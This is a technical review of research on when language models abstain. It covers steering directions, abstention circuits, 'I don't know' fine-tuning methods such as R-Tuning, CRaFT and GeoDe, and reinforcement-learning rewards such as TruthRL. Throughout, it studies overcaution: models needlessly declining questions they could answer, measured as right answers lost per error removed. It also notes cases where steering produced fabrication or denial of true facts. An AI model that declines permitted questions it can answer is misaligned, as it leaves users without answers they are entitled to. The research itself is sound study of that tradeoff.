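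Che and Li also measured the effect on known names. They paired each question about a known name with one about an unknown name, then copied the signal's value from the second question into the first. They also did the reverse. They tested both the published feature and a direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names. The table shows their results converted into changes per 100 questions.

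| Signal | Extra known-name questions declined | Fewer unknown-name questions declined (reverse test) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, published unknown-name feature | about 3 | about 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, average-difference direction | about 7 | about 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average-difference direction | about 40 | about 3 |

The effects of the published feature are too small to distinguish from chance. In Llama, however, a realistic "unknown" value made the model decline about 40 more of every 100 questions about names it knew. Giving it the "known" value on unfamiliar names had almost no effect, perhaps because other parts of the model made up for the change. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, so a developer who found such a direction in one model could not assume it would work the same way in another.

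Recognizing a name is also different from knowing the fact a question asks for. The same question can use a common name, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, or a rare alias, such as BFP4F. Across 500 pairs of questions, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the alias. Che and Li recovered nearly all of this gain by copying the full list of numbers from the common name to the alias, but none of it by copying only the known-name feature.

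*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* provides stronger evidence that detecting an unknown name and declining to answer are separate. In this 2026 study of four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, one direction separated fake names from real ones perfectly, but steering along it barely changed the models' behaviour and could make fabrication worse. Another direction did produce refusals but was weak at detecting fake names. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.20, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

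A model draws on its confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering changed how often a model abstained. About 67% of the effect came through a change in the model's confidence in its possible answers, and 26% through a change in how it acted on that confidence. These percentages don't measure how many answers the model knew but stopped giving.

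### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers a question. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions had no available answer, either because they concerned unsolved problems or future events, or because they came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

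Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any that would begin an abstention. A positive difference predicted that the model would answer, and this prediction matched the full response 97.6% of the time. The difference also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about whether a question was answerable.

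To find the parts of the model that decide whether it answers, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and to the other main processing block in each layer. They trained the gates to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the rest, while applying pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. The parts whose gates did not move with this pressure formed the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

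Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group by up to three times. They also trained a small separate network to read the circuit's activity and decide whether to answer. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last figure for unanswerable questions is calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
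| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify parts that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Amplify parts that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Let a separate network decide | about 25% | 12.7% |

Amplifying the abstention parts withheld about one more answer to an answerable question for each unsupported answer it prevented. The ratio could be much worse in ordinary use. If only 10 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, the same change would prevent about one unsupported answer and withhold between eight and nine more answers to answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not grade the answers, so it is unclear how many of the withheld ones would have been right.

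Experiments that removed parts instead of amplifying them suggest why this is so blunt. Removing the abstention parts made models answer more often but lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, whereas removing the answering parts lowered it by 0.17. The abstention parts therefore act largely as a general reluctance, and the answering parts carry more of the information about which questions are answerable. This fits the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognition overrides a default of not answering.

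The separate network reduced both kinds of mistake, so the model's own decision wasn't using all the available information. But every unsupported answer in this study was to a question without an available answer. Nguyen and colleagues list as outside their scope errors on questions where an answer exists but the model hasn't learned it, such as an obscure person's birthday.

Instructions can be as indiscriminate as amplification. *Dr. No* (2026), which mainly concerns models that answer questions about images, found that a prompt encouraging abstention also increased needless abstention on answerable questions.

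### Steering only the doubtful answers

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary factual questions to find a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses, from a plain answer through "maybe" to "I don't know". They compared expressed doubt with how much the meaning of a model's answers varied when they asked the same question several times. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two had a correlation of 0.59 on one set of trivia questions but only 0.05 on a set about less popular subjects, so the model could be unsure of an answer and still state it plainly.

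Ji and colleagues therefore steered a model only when its answers varied more than its wording suggested, and they steered more strongly when the gap was larger. The next table shows the results per 100 questions, averaged over three question sets. The last column gives the ratio that random withholding would produce.

| Model | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost | Right lost per wrong removed | If withheld at random |
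|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 2.16 |

For all four models, this is far better than withholding answers at random. Some of the remaining wrong answers also became hedged. For the smaller Llama, confident errors fell by 10.1 per 100 questions, of which 3.4 were answers that were still wrong but now hedged.

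Ji and colleagues did not report separately how many known questions the models declined. The smaller Llama lost a net 2.1 of its 48.5 right answers, or about 4%. The researchers attribute such losses to noise in the measure of uncertainty. Repeated answers can agree on the fact but add different details, which makes the model look less sure than it is.

Some of the benefit came from disturbing the model on doubtful questions, regardless of the direction used. On Natural Questions, a random direction cut the smaller Llama's confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the uncertainty direction at the same strength cut them to 26.2%.

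### Side effects of steering towards abstention

Steering a model towards abstention can make it deny a true fact instead of saying that it doesn't know. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) asked three models who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). Under steering, one model replied that there was no record of any such person, and another that neither man had children. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

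Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. They found each direction by comparing questions that differed in only a phrase or two, such as one naming a real novel and one naming an invented novel. Adding any of the three directions at some layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. They graphed this increase without giving a number, and they did not check whether the withheld answers would have been right.

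The three directions overlapped slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, but enough that changing one kind of abstention affected another. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a character who doesn't exist. A developer trying to reduce needless safety refusals could therefore cause more fabrication.

### Clear-cut names and small models

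Many of these experiments used unusually clear cases. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name the model knew only a little about, and other researchers used invented names. Real questions often fall in between, because a model may know a footballer's club but not his birthday. It is harder to detect whether the model knows the answer in these cases. The best feature Ferrando and colleagues found for predicting wrong answers in a small Gemma model had an AUROC of only 0.73, whereas *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reported perfect separation of fake names from real ones.

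Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models know more facts, and their developers may have trained them differently to abstain, so the same direction may have a weaker or different effect in them. Even among small models, Ferrando and colleagues found weaker steering effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B.

Some results do hold in other settings. Itai and colleagues found nearly the same steering effects whether or not Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering. Nguyen and colleagues found circuits in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. They also tested their separate network on two new question sets, and it improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and question set. The average gain was 6.9 points, compared with 12.2 on the kinds of questions used in training.

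## Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples

Steering acts on a model each time it runs, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. To teach abstention, researchers usually follow four steps:

1. Put every question in a training set to the model.
2. Compare the model's answers with the reference answers.
3. Keep a correct answer as the desired reply where the model was right, and make "I don't know" the desired reply where it was wrong.
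4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.

The training examples show which questions to decline but not why. Fine-tuning only makes the desired replies more likely, so it can teach a model to decline selectively only if those questions differ from the others in some way that is reflected in the model's internal state.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), one of two papers that established the method, asked a model each question once. Its main version kept the reference answer to every question and added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, which teaches hedging. A variant replaced the answer altogether, and later papers mostly use the name R-Tuning for that version. For models that either answer or abstain, the original paper measured accuracy only on the questions a model answered, which can't show how many right answers it withheld.

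Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, took questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, asked each one ten times, and labelled it known only if all ten answers were right. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the resulting "Idk" data and tested it on 11,313 other TriviaQA questions.

### The cost in right answers

In this experiment, tuning probably lowered accuracy by about 25 points on TriviaQA and 13 on Natural Questions, which is more than Zhu and colleagues report. They cite falls from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The second figure in each pair is the tuned model's accuracy, but the first is the share of test questions labelled known. The untuned model also got some of the other questions right, so its accuracy was higher. When Zhu and colleagues tested the same untuned model, it scored 54.0% on TriviaQA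 and 29.3% on Natural Questions.

Training also removed many errors. On TriviaQA, 6.0% of the tuned model's responses were wrong, compared with 46.0% for the untuned model in Zhu and colleagues' test. The tuned model lost about 0.64 right answers per error removed, compared with 1.17 for withholding answers at random. On Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues reported only a combined figure for wrong answers and needless abstentions, which was 30.1% of responses. Training must therefore have removed at least 40 errors per 100 questions and lost no more than about 0.33 right answers per error removed, compared with 0.41 for random withholding. These ratios are approximate because the two teams used different prompts.

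### How much of the loss was lucky guessing

We can use the labels to separate steady knowledge from guesses. The table shows the tuned model's results on TriviaQA as percentages of all test questions.

| | Labelled known | Labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Declined | 19.2 | 46.2 |

The model declined 43% of the questions that its untuned version had answered correctly ten times out of ten. A model with an even chance of being right on each try would get all ten right on only one question in 1,024, so lucky guessing can't explain these losses. Some labels were wrong because a program graded the answers by searching for the reference answer in the text, but its grades match those of human graders about 90% of the time. Of the roughly 25 right answers lost per 100 questions, about 19 were on questions labelled known. At most about 6 were on questions where the model's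 knowledge was less certain, and only some of those would have been lucky guesses.

Even so, the tuned model would pass the test on declined questions at a threshold of 0.5. It declined about 65 of every 100 questions, and the untuned model would have answered about 25 of those (39%) correctly.

The labelling rule was very strict. If the model has a 0.9 chance of answering a question correctly, it will give ten right answers in a row only 35% of the time, so about two thirds of such questions would be labelled "I don't know". Cheng and colleagues found that a less strict rule produced more right answers and fewer abstentions. But the strict rule does not explain the 43%, because those questions had passed it.

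Larger models needlessly declined fewer questions. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did so on 17.5% of the test set, and the 70-billion-parameter version on 10.8%. Still, at all three sizes, about three in ten of the questions the model declined were labelled known. The saved version of the 70-billion-parameter model that scored best on validation data also tended to decline many known questions, so the researchers used the final version from training instead.

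Training a model on labels made for a different model can make it decline many questions it could answer. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels based on which questions Baichuan2 could answer correctly, Llama declined 81% of the questions it had reliably answered before, and its wrong answers fell to 1.7%.

### Conflicting labels

Zhu and colleagues propose two reasons why this training makes models decline questions they can answer. One, which they call *static conflict*, is that questions that produce similar internal states in the model get opposite labels. For example, a model might be able to give one footballer's birthday but not his teammate's, and training it to decline the question about the teammate makes it more likely to decline the other one too.

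To measure this, Zhu and colleagues represented each question by the list of numbers in the model's last layer. For every "I don't know" example, they found the most similar question among those that kept their answers. Their conflict rate is

(number of "I don't know" examples whose closest match is above a similarity cut-off) / (number of "I don't know" examples).

Similarity is measured as cosine similarity, and they highlighted a cut-off of 0.97, which only near-identical states exceed. They found substantial conflict across several models and question sets. The conflict rate tends to rise with the number of answered examples, because a larger set offers more chances of a close match. Rates can therefore be compared fairly only between sets of similar size.

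The other proposed cause is *dynamic conflict*. Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers to questions it used to get wrong, while the training data still labels them "I don't know". To look for this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on up to 1,629 multiple-choice questions that it already answered correctly with high confidence, then measured its correctness again on the whole set of 14,042. In the run with 1,000 of these questions, correctness rose on 69% of the 5,175 questions where it had started below 0.5.

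This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Correctness on these questions was the probability the model assigned to the right option, and any increase counted, so a question that went from 0.10 to 0.11 would be among the 69%. In the same run, correctness rose on only about 13% of the questions that had started at 0.5 or above, so part of the change may come from probabilities moving towards the middle rather than from a gain in knowledge. On TriviaQA, where correctness was the share of ten answers that were right, it rose on only 12% to 23% of the weak questions.

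### Other causes of lost answers

Fine-tuning can make a model lose some right answers even without any "I don't know" examples. As a control, *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA questions with all their reference answers left in place. The model's right answers on other TriviaQA questions fell from 66.8% to 60.0%. It still answered every question, so its wrong answers rose by the same amount. When a model is tuned to say "I don't know", the drop in right answers from the original model therefore includes both answers it withholds and answers it now gets wrong because of fine-tuning.

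The proportion of "I don't know" examples in the training data matters too. Both Zhu teams used four for every answered example, although Llama 3 8B gets about two thirds of TriviaQA questions right. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share with answers. Right and wrong answers both increased with that share, so a developer can adjust it to make a model more or less cautious. The team concluded that this kind of training can't eliminate both over-abstention and errors at once.

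The order of training can add to the loss of correct answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained both to admit ignorance and to refuse harmful requests. The models gave substantially fewer correct answers when the safety training came first, but not when it came second.

### CRaFT

Zhu and colleagues designed a method called CRaFT to remove both kinds of conflict from the training data. It works as follows:

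1. Ask the model each training question and record its correctness and its certainty. For open-ended questions, correctness is the share of ten answers that are right, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to each other.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers correctly and with certainty, then measure correctness again.
3. Treat questions above a correctness threshold as candidates for keeping their answers.
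4. Treat questions below the threshold as candidates for "I don't know" only if correctness fell during the rehearsal. Discard the rest, since the model may be learning them.
5. Keep the answered candidates with the highest certainty and the "I don't know" candidates with the lowest.
6. Fine-tune the original model on what remains.

Step 5 leaves a gap between the two groups, which is meant to reduce static conflict. It also removes questions that the model very consistently gets wrong, so CRaFT does little to train the model to decline questions where it is most confidently wrong.

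The table compares CRaFT with plain fine-tuning, which chose examples by correctness alone. Each cell gives right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. The models were trained on the general multiple-choice set for the two multiple-choice tests and on TriviaQA for the other two tests.

| Model and question set | Original | Plain fine-tuning | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, general multiple choice | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
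| Llama 2 7B, science multiple choice | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, general multiple choice | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, science multiple choice | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
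| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-abstention, but it gave fewer right answers than plain fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its advantage is that it removes errors. It beat plain fine-tuning on their Truthful Helpfulness Score in all eight comparisons, and with an error penalty of 1 it did better in six.

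On TriviaQA, CRaFT and plain fine-tuning lost about the same number of right answers for each error they removed (0.47 and 0.46 for Llama 2, 1.04 and 1.07 for Llama 3). This is a modest improvement, because a model normally loses more right answers per error removed as it becomes more cautious, but CRaFT does not recover the right answers that were lost.

Selecting examples by certainty without the rehearsal did recover some right answers on the two open-ended question sets, where models gave 3.7 to 5.1 more per 100 questions than after plain fine-tuning. They also gave 2.2 to 16 more wrong answers per 100, and the extra right answers outnumbered the extra wrong ones only for Llama 2 on TriviaQA. On the multiple-choice sets, models gave fewer right answers than after plain fine-tuning.

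A simple instruction sometimes lost fewer right answers per error removed than fine-tuning did. When Zhu and colleagues told the untuned Llama 3 to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, it lost 0.44 right answers per error removed on Natural Questions. With plain fine-tuning, it lost 0.68.

### Penalising needless abstention

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only the desired reply. Cheng and colleagues also tried *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For a known question, the preferred reply was a right answer and the rejected one was "I don't know", so the training directly discouraged the model from withholding answers it knew. For an unknown question, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer.

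They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of the Idk data and applied DPO with the other half. Right answers on TriviaQA rose from 28.6% with fine-tuning alone to 39.3%, but the model also answered more of the questions labelled unknown (16.4% of the test set, up from 8.8%). On Natural Questions, for every 100 questions, the model gave 5.0 more right answers and answered 8.4 more questions labelled unknown. DPO thus recovered many right answers on the kind of questions used in training, but partly by making the model less cautious in general.

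### Choosing examples by their effect on training

The GRAIT method selects "I don't know" examples by their *gradients*, which show how training on an example would change the model's parameters. It picks those whose effect is closest to the average for the "I don't know" group. It then gives more weight to examples that encourage the model to abstain more on questions it can't answer than on questions it can.

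GRAIT produced fewer wrong answers than R-Tuning in all eight combinations of model and question set, but also fewer right answers in all eight. The loss of right answers was sometimes small compared with the drop in wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, right answers fell from 56.6% to 55.3% while wrong answers fell from 28.3% to 18.3%. But on the general multiple-choice set, the same model gave 13.5 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 14.7 fewer wrong ones.

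Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested GRAIT with and without its weighting step, which is meant to reduce over-abstention. The step recovered between 0.3 and 1.7 right answers per 100 questions, and errors never rose by more than 1.4. The gain may be small because training examples that strongly pushed the model to abstain on unknown questions usually also pushed it to abstain on known ones (the two effects had a correlation of 0.886). They concluded that over-abstention can be reduced but not eliminated.

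These results depend heavily on how the model is trained. The GRAIT experiments trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), while the CRaFT experiments on open-ended questions trained the whole model. After plain fine-tuning on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B declined 57% of Natural Questions in the CRaFT experiments. In the GRAIT experiments it declined none, but its right answers fell from 40.3% to 25.1%.

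### Discarding doubtful examples

An and colleagues blame over-abstention on noisy labels, including those from lucky guesses. Their method, GeoDe, trains a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right. Near the boundary between predicted right and predicted wrong answers, the probe did little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6. GeoDe keeps only the quarter of the training questions farthest from that boundary, labels them by the probe's prediction, and fine-tunes the model on them.

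On TriviaQA, GeoDe scored higher than R-Tuning on a combined score for known questions (80.9 vs. 77.3 with Llama 3 8B, and 77.7 vs. 75.8 with Qwen3-8B). This score falls both when a model withholds a known answer and when it gives a wrong one, so it doesn't show how many right answers GeoDe recovered.

Another experiment suggests that lucky guesses may not be the main problem. An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on questions it had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. This removed nearly all lucky guesses from the labels, but the model scored 75.5 on known TriviaQA questions, no better than R-Tuning's 75.8. It did get better at declining unknown questions.

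The paper reports right and wrong answers separately for questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A harder version added a related passage that did not contain the answer. The table also includes *Probe-Tuning*, an earlier method that uses a probe's predictions as labels but keeps the doubtful questions. The probe can read the model's state either before or after the model answers.

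| Method | Right / wrong | Right / wrong, with distracting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2 / 28.8 | 63.8 / 36.2 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 / 11.8 | 50.4 / 15.3 |
| Probe-Tuning, before answering | 67.3 / 13.0 | 63.3 / 16.8 |
| GeoDe, before answering | 51.5 / 9.2 | 49.1 / 11.4 |
| Probe-Tuning, after answering | 54.8 / 11.9 | 50.0 / 15.7 |
| GeoDe, after answering | 55.8 / 9.2 | 53.4 / 13.0 |

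Discarding doubtful questions helped when the probe read the state after the answer. With the distracting passage, it added 3.4 right answers per 100 questions and removed 2.7 errors. When the probe read the state before the answer, discarding them removed 4 or 5 errors but lost 14 to 16 right answers.

Probe-Tuning before answering has the best result in the table if an error counts against a model as much as a right answer counts for it. With the distracting passage, it removed 19.4 errors per 100 questions, with a net loss of 0.5 right answers. An and colleagues' summary score ranks it below GeoDe with the later reading, because the score weights abstaining on unknown questions as heavily as answering known ones. These questions test reading more than memory, so the result may not carry over to facts a model has to recall.

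Other recent comparisons found the same tradeoff. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested ways of matching training data to a model's knowledge. The version that abstained on the most unanswerable questions also had the largest share of its abstentions on answerable ones. In *DeclineCraft*, the Trust-Align models were only about as accurate as their untuned versions on the answerable questions they still attempted.

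### Errors about familiar subjects

Better labels may also do little to reduce some of the errors users most need removed. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on what a model has stored about a subject from errors that don't. Its fine-tuning experiments paired 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error with "I don't know" replies, and kept the correct answers to 1,000 other questions.

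Models trained on the baseless errors learned to decline other questions of that kind, but they declined only 28% of the questions where the error drew on stored associations. Training directly on errors of this second kind raised the figure only to 33%. The internal states behind these errors varied from subject to subject, so the model had no common pattern to learn. Adding more "I don't know" examples could make a model withhold more correct answers while most of these errors remained.

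## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers

The labels in fine-tuning data reflect what a model had learned before fine-tuning began. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's replies during training, so it can discourage an answer early on and reward it later if the model has since learned the fact. It also lets a developer set the penalty for a wrong answer directly, as a number in the reward.

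Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt seems to have little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told 11 leading models the penalty, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models almost never abstained, and they gave about as many wrong answers at a penalty of 100 as at a penalty of 1. The paper therefore proposes applying the penalty during training.

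### How GRPO compares responses

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with the common reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. (They are not the team behind SimpleQA.) Their training method was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which judges each response against other responses to the same question:

1. The model gives several responses to a question, for example eight.
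2. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer, which determines its reward.
3. Each response gets an *advantage*, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A further term, the *KL penalty*, discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

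Suppose a group has only two responses, and one is an abstention. If the other is wrong, the average reward is −0.5. The abstention scores above average, so training makes it more likely. If the other is right, the average is 0.5, and training makes the abstention less likely. A right-or-wrong reward gives −1 to both abstentions and errors, so an abstention can never score above average. When Wei and colleagues used that reward, abstentions soon almost disappeared.

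In larger groups, one right answer isn't always enough to discourage abstention. The average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training still reinforces the abstentions, though less than the right answer. It discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which matches the threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues class every group that contains both an abstention and a right answer as one that discourages abstention, which is true of pairs but not always of larger groups. In their training runs, abstentions did become rarer in those groups and more common in groups with no right answer.

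### What TruthRL costs in right answers

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual question set, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average percentages of right, wrong and declined responses when the models had no documents to consult. The declined percentages are calculated from the other two.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined |
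|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

TruthRL made 32.6 fewer errors per 100 questions than the untrained Llama and gave only 1.1 fewer right answers, a loss of about 0.03 right answers per error removed. For Qwen, the loss was 0.08. R-Tuning lost 0.62 right answers per error removed from Llama, slightly more than the 0.60 that would have been lost by withholding answers at random.

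However, comparing TruthRL with the untrained model understates how many right answers it withholds, because reinforcement learning also makes models better at answering. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's advantage over a separate filter came from this improvement. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward is a better comparison because it shows how many questions the same method can teach a model to answer. Compared with that model, TruthRL lost 5.7 of Llama's 36.7 right answers (16%) and 10.0 of Qwen's 28.6 (35%). The number of right answers lost per error removed rises to 0.13 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen.

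The difference is even clearer when the models can consult documents. The untrained Llama then got 37.7% of questions right, the TruthRL version 44.4%, and the accuracy-trained version 52.2%. TruthRL gave 6.7 more right answers per 100 questions than the untrained model, but 7.8 fewer than the accuracy-trained one.

Most of the answers that the TruthRL models withheld would have been wrong. Without documents, the accuracy-trained Llama answered 48.5 more questions per 100 than the TruthRL version but got only 5.7 more right. If the two models had learned the same facts, about 12% of the withheld answers would have been right. The figure is about 15% for Qwen, and 21% for Llama with documents. All three are far below the 50% threshold, so TruthRL passes the test on declined questions.

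Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels like those used in fine-tuning. They labelled a question unknown if the original model got it wrong in all 256 attempts, and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on it. With documents, Llama's right answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%, and its errors stayed at about 19%. The researchers think the labels became outdated as the model learned during training.

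In *KARL*, a separate team (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same two models with the same reward, and the models lost far more right answers. The team trained them on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions and tested them on other questions from that set.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
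| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |

Llama gave 38% fewer right answers than its accuracy-trained version, and Qwen gave 68% fewer. The accuracy-trained Llama would have got about 40% of the declined questions right, and the accuracy-trained Qwen about 30%. Both averages are below 50%, but Llama declined more than half the test set, so those questions could include many that the accuracy-trained version would usually have got right.

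### Changing the reward for abstaining

A developer can make a model more or less cautious by giving abstention a reward other than 0. If an abstention earns *a* and the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it is better than abstaining when p is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG with Llama, which was given documents. The percentages of right answers are calculated from their other results.

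| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Here the model responded much as the theory predicts. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 lost 0.15 right answers per error removed, and raising it again to 0.75 lost 1.7. Withholding answers that have a 0.5 to 0.75 chance of being right should lose between 1 and 3 right answers per error removed, so 1.7 is reasonable. Wei and colleagues preferred a reward of 0 because it gave the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score has a threshold of 0.5, so a model trained for the same threshold has an advantage.

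*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four options. The table shows the percentages of right, wrong and declined responses.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
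|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite went from answering nearly every question to answering none within a narrow range of rewards for declining. It got about half the questions right when it answered them all, so at a reward of 0, answering everything and declining everything would have scored about the same. At a reward of 0.3, declining everything was far better than answering everything, but answering selectively would probably have been better still. With a reward of 0, Granite had answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the 65% needed for answering to beat declining at a reward of 0.3. This evidence is thin, because the test had only about 100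 questions and Granite answered about 21 of them.

Qwen changed more gradually. At the highest reward, it still answered more than half the questions and got 82% of those right. Compared with its run at a reward of −0.5, it gave 0.43 fewer right answers for each error it avoided. The loss was larger compared with the untrained model, which got 67.5% right when it had no "I don't know" option. The run at −0.5 got only 60.6% right even though it answered every question, so some of this loss came from training rather than abstention.

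Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach abstention, because it can reinforce only responses that the model sometimes gives. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of a set of hard mathematics problems. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it got 66% of the problems right and never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning the model on "I don't know" examples first. With a reward of 0, that version abstained on 96% of the problems and got 1.9% right. The fine-tuning had made the model worse at mathematics as well as more cautious. With a reward of −0.95, it abstained on only 5% of the problems but still got just 25% right.

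Zhang and colleagues also used TruthRL in the experiments where they found coverage hard to adjust. They tried abstention rewards from −1 to 0, and the only large change was an abrupt drop in coverage between −1 and −0.9. A reward of −0.9 implies a threshold of 0.05, at which a model should decline almost no questions.

### How normalisation erases the size of the penalty

The likely explanation is the division by the standard deviation in GRPO. Suppose a group of G responses contains k answers that all earn the reward r, and the rest are abstentions that earn 0. The mean reward is kr/G, and the standard deviation is |r| × √(k(G − k))/G. Each answer therefore has the advantage

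(r − kr/G) ÷ (|r| × √(k(G − k))/G) = ±√((G − k)/k),

with a plus sign if the answers are right and a minus sign if they are wrong. The size of r has cancelled out. With one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The same cancellation happens whenever a group contains only two reward values.

This also fits the sudden drop in coverage. Many groups on hard questions contain only errors and abstentions. When both earn −1, all the advantages are 0. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 creates a small difference, which the division scales up, so in those groups training pushes the model towards abstention as hard as it would at a reward of 0.

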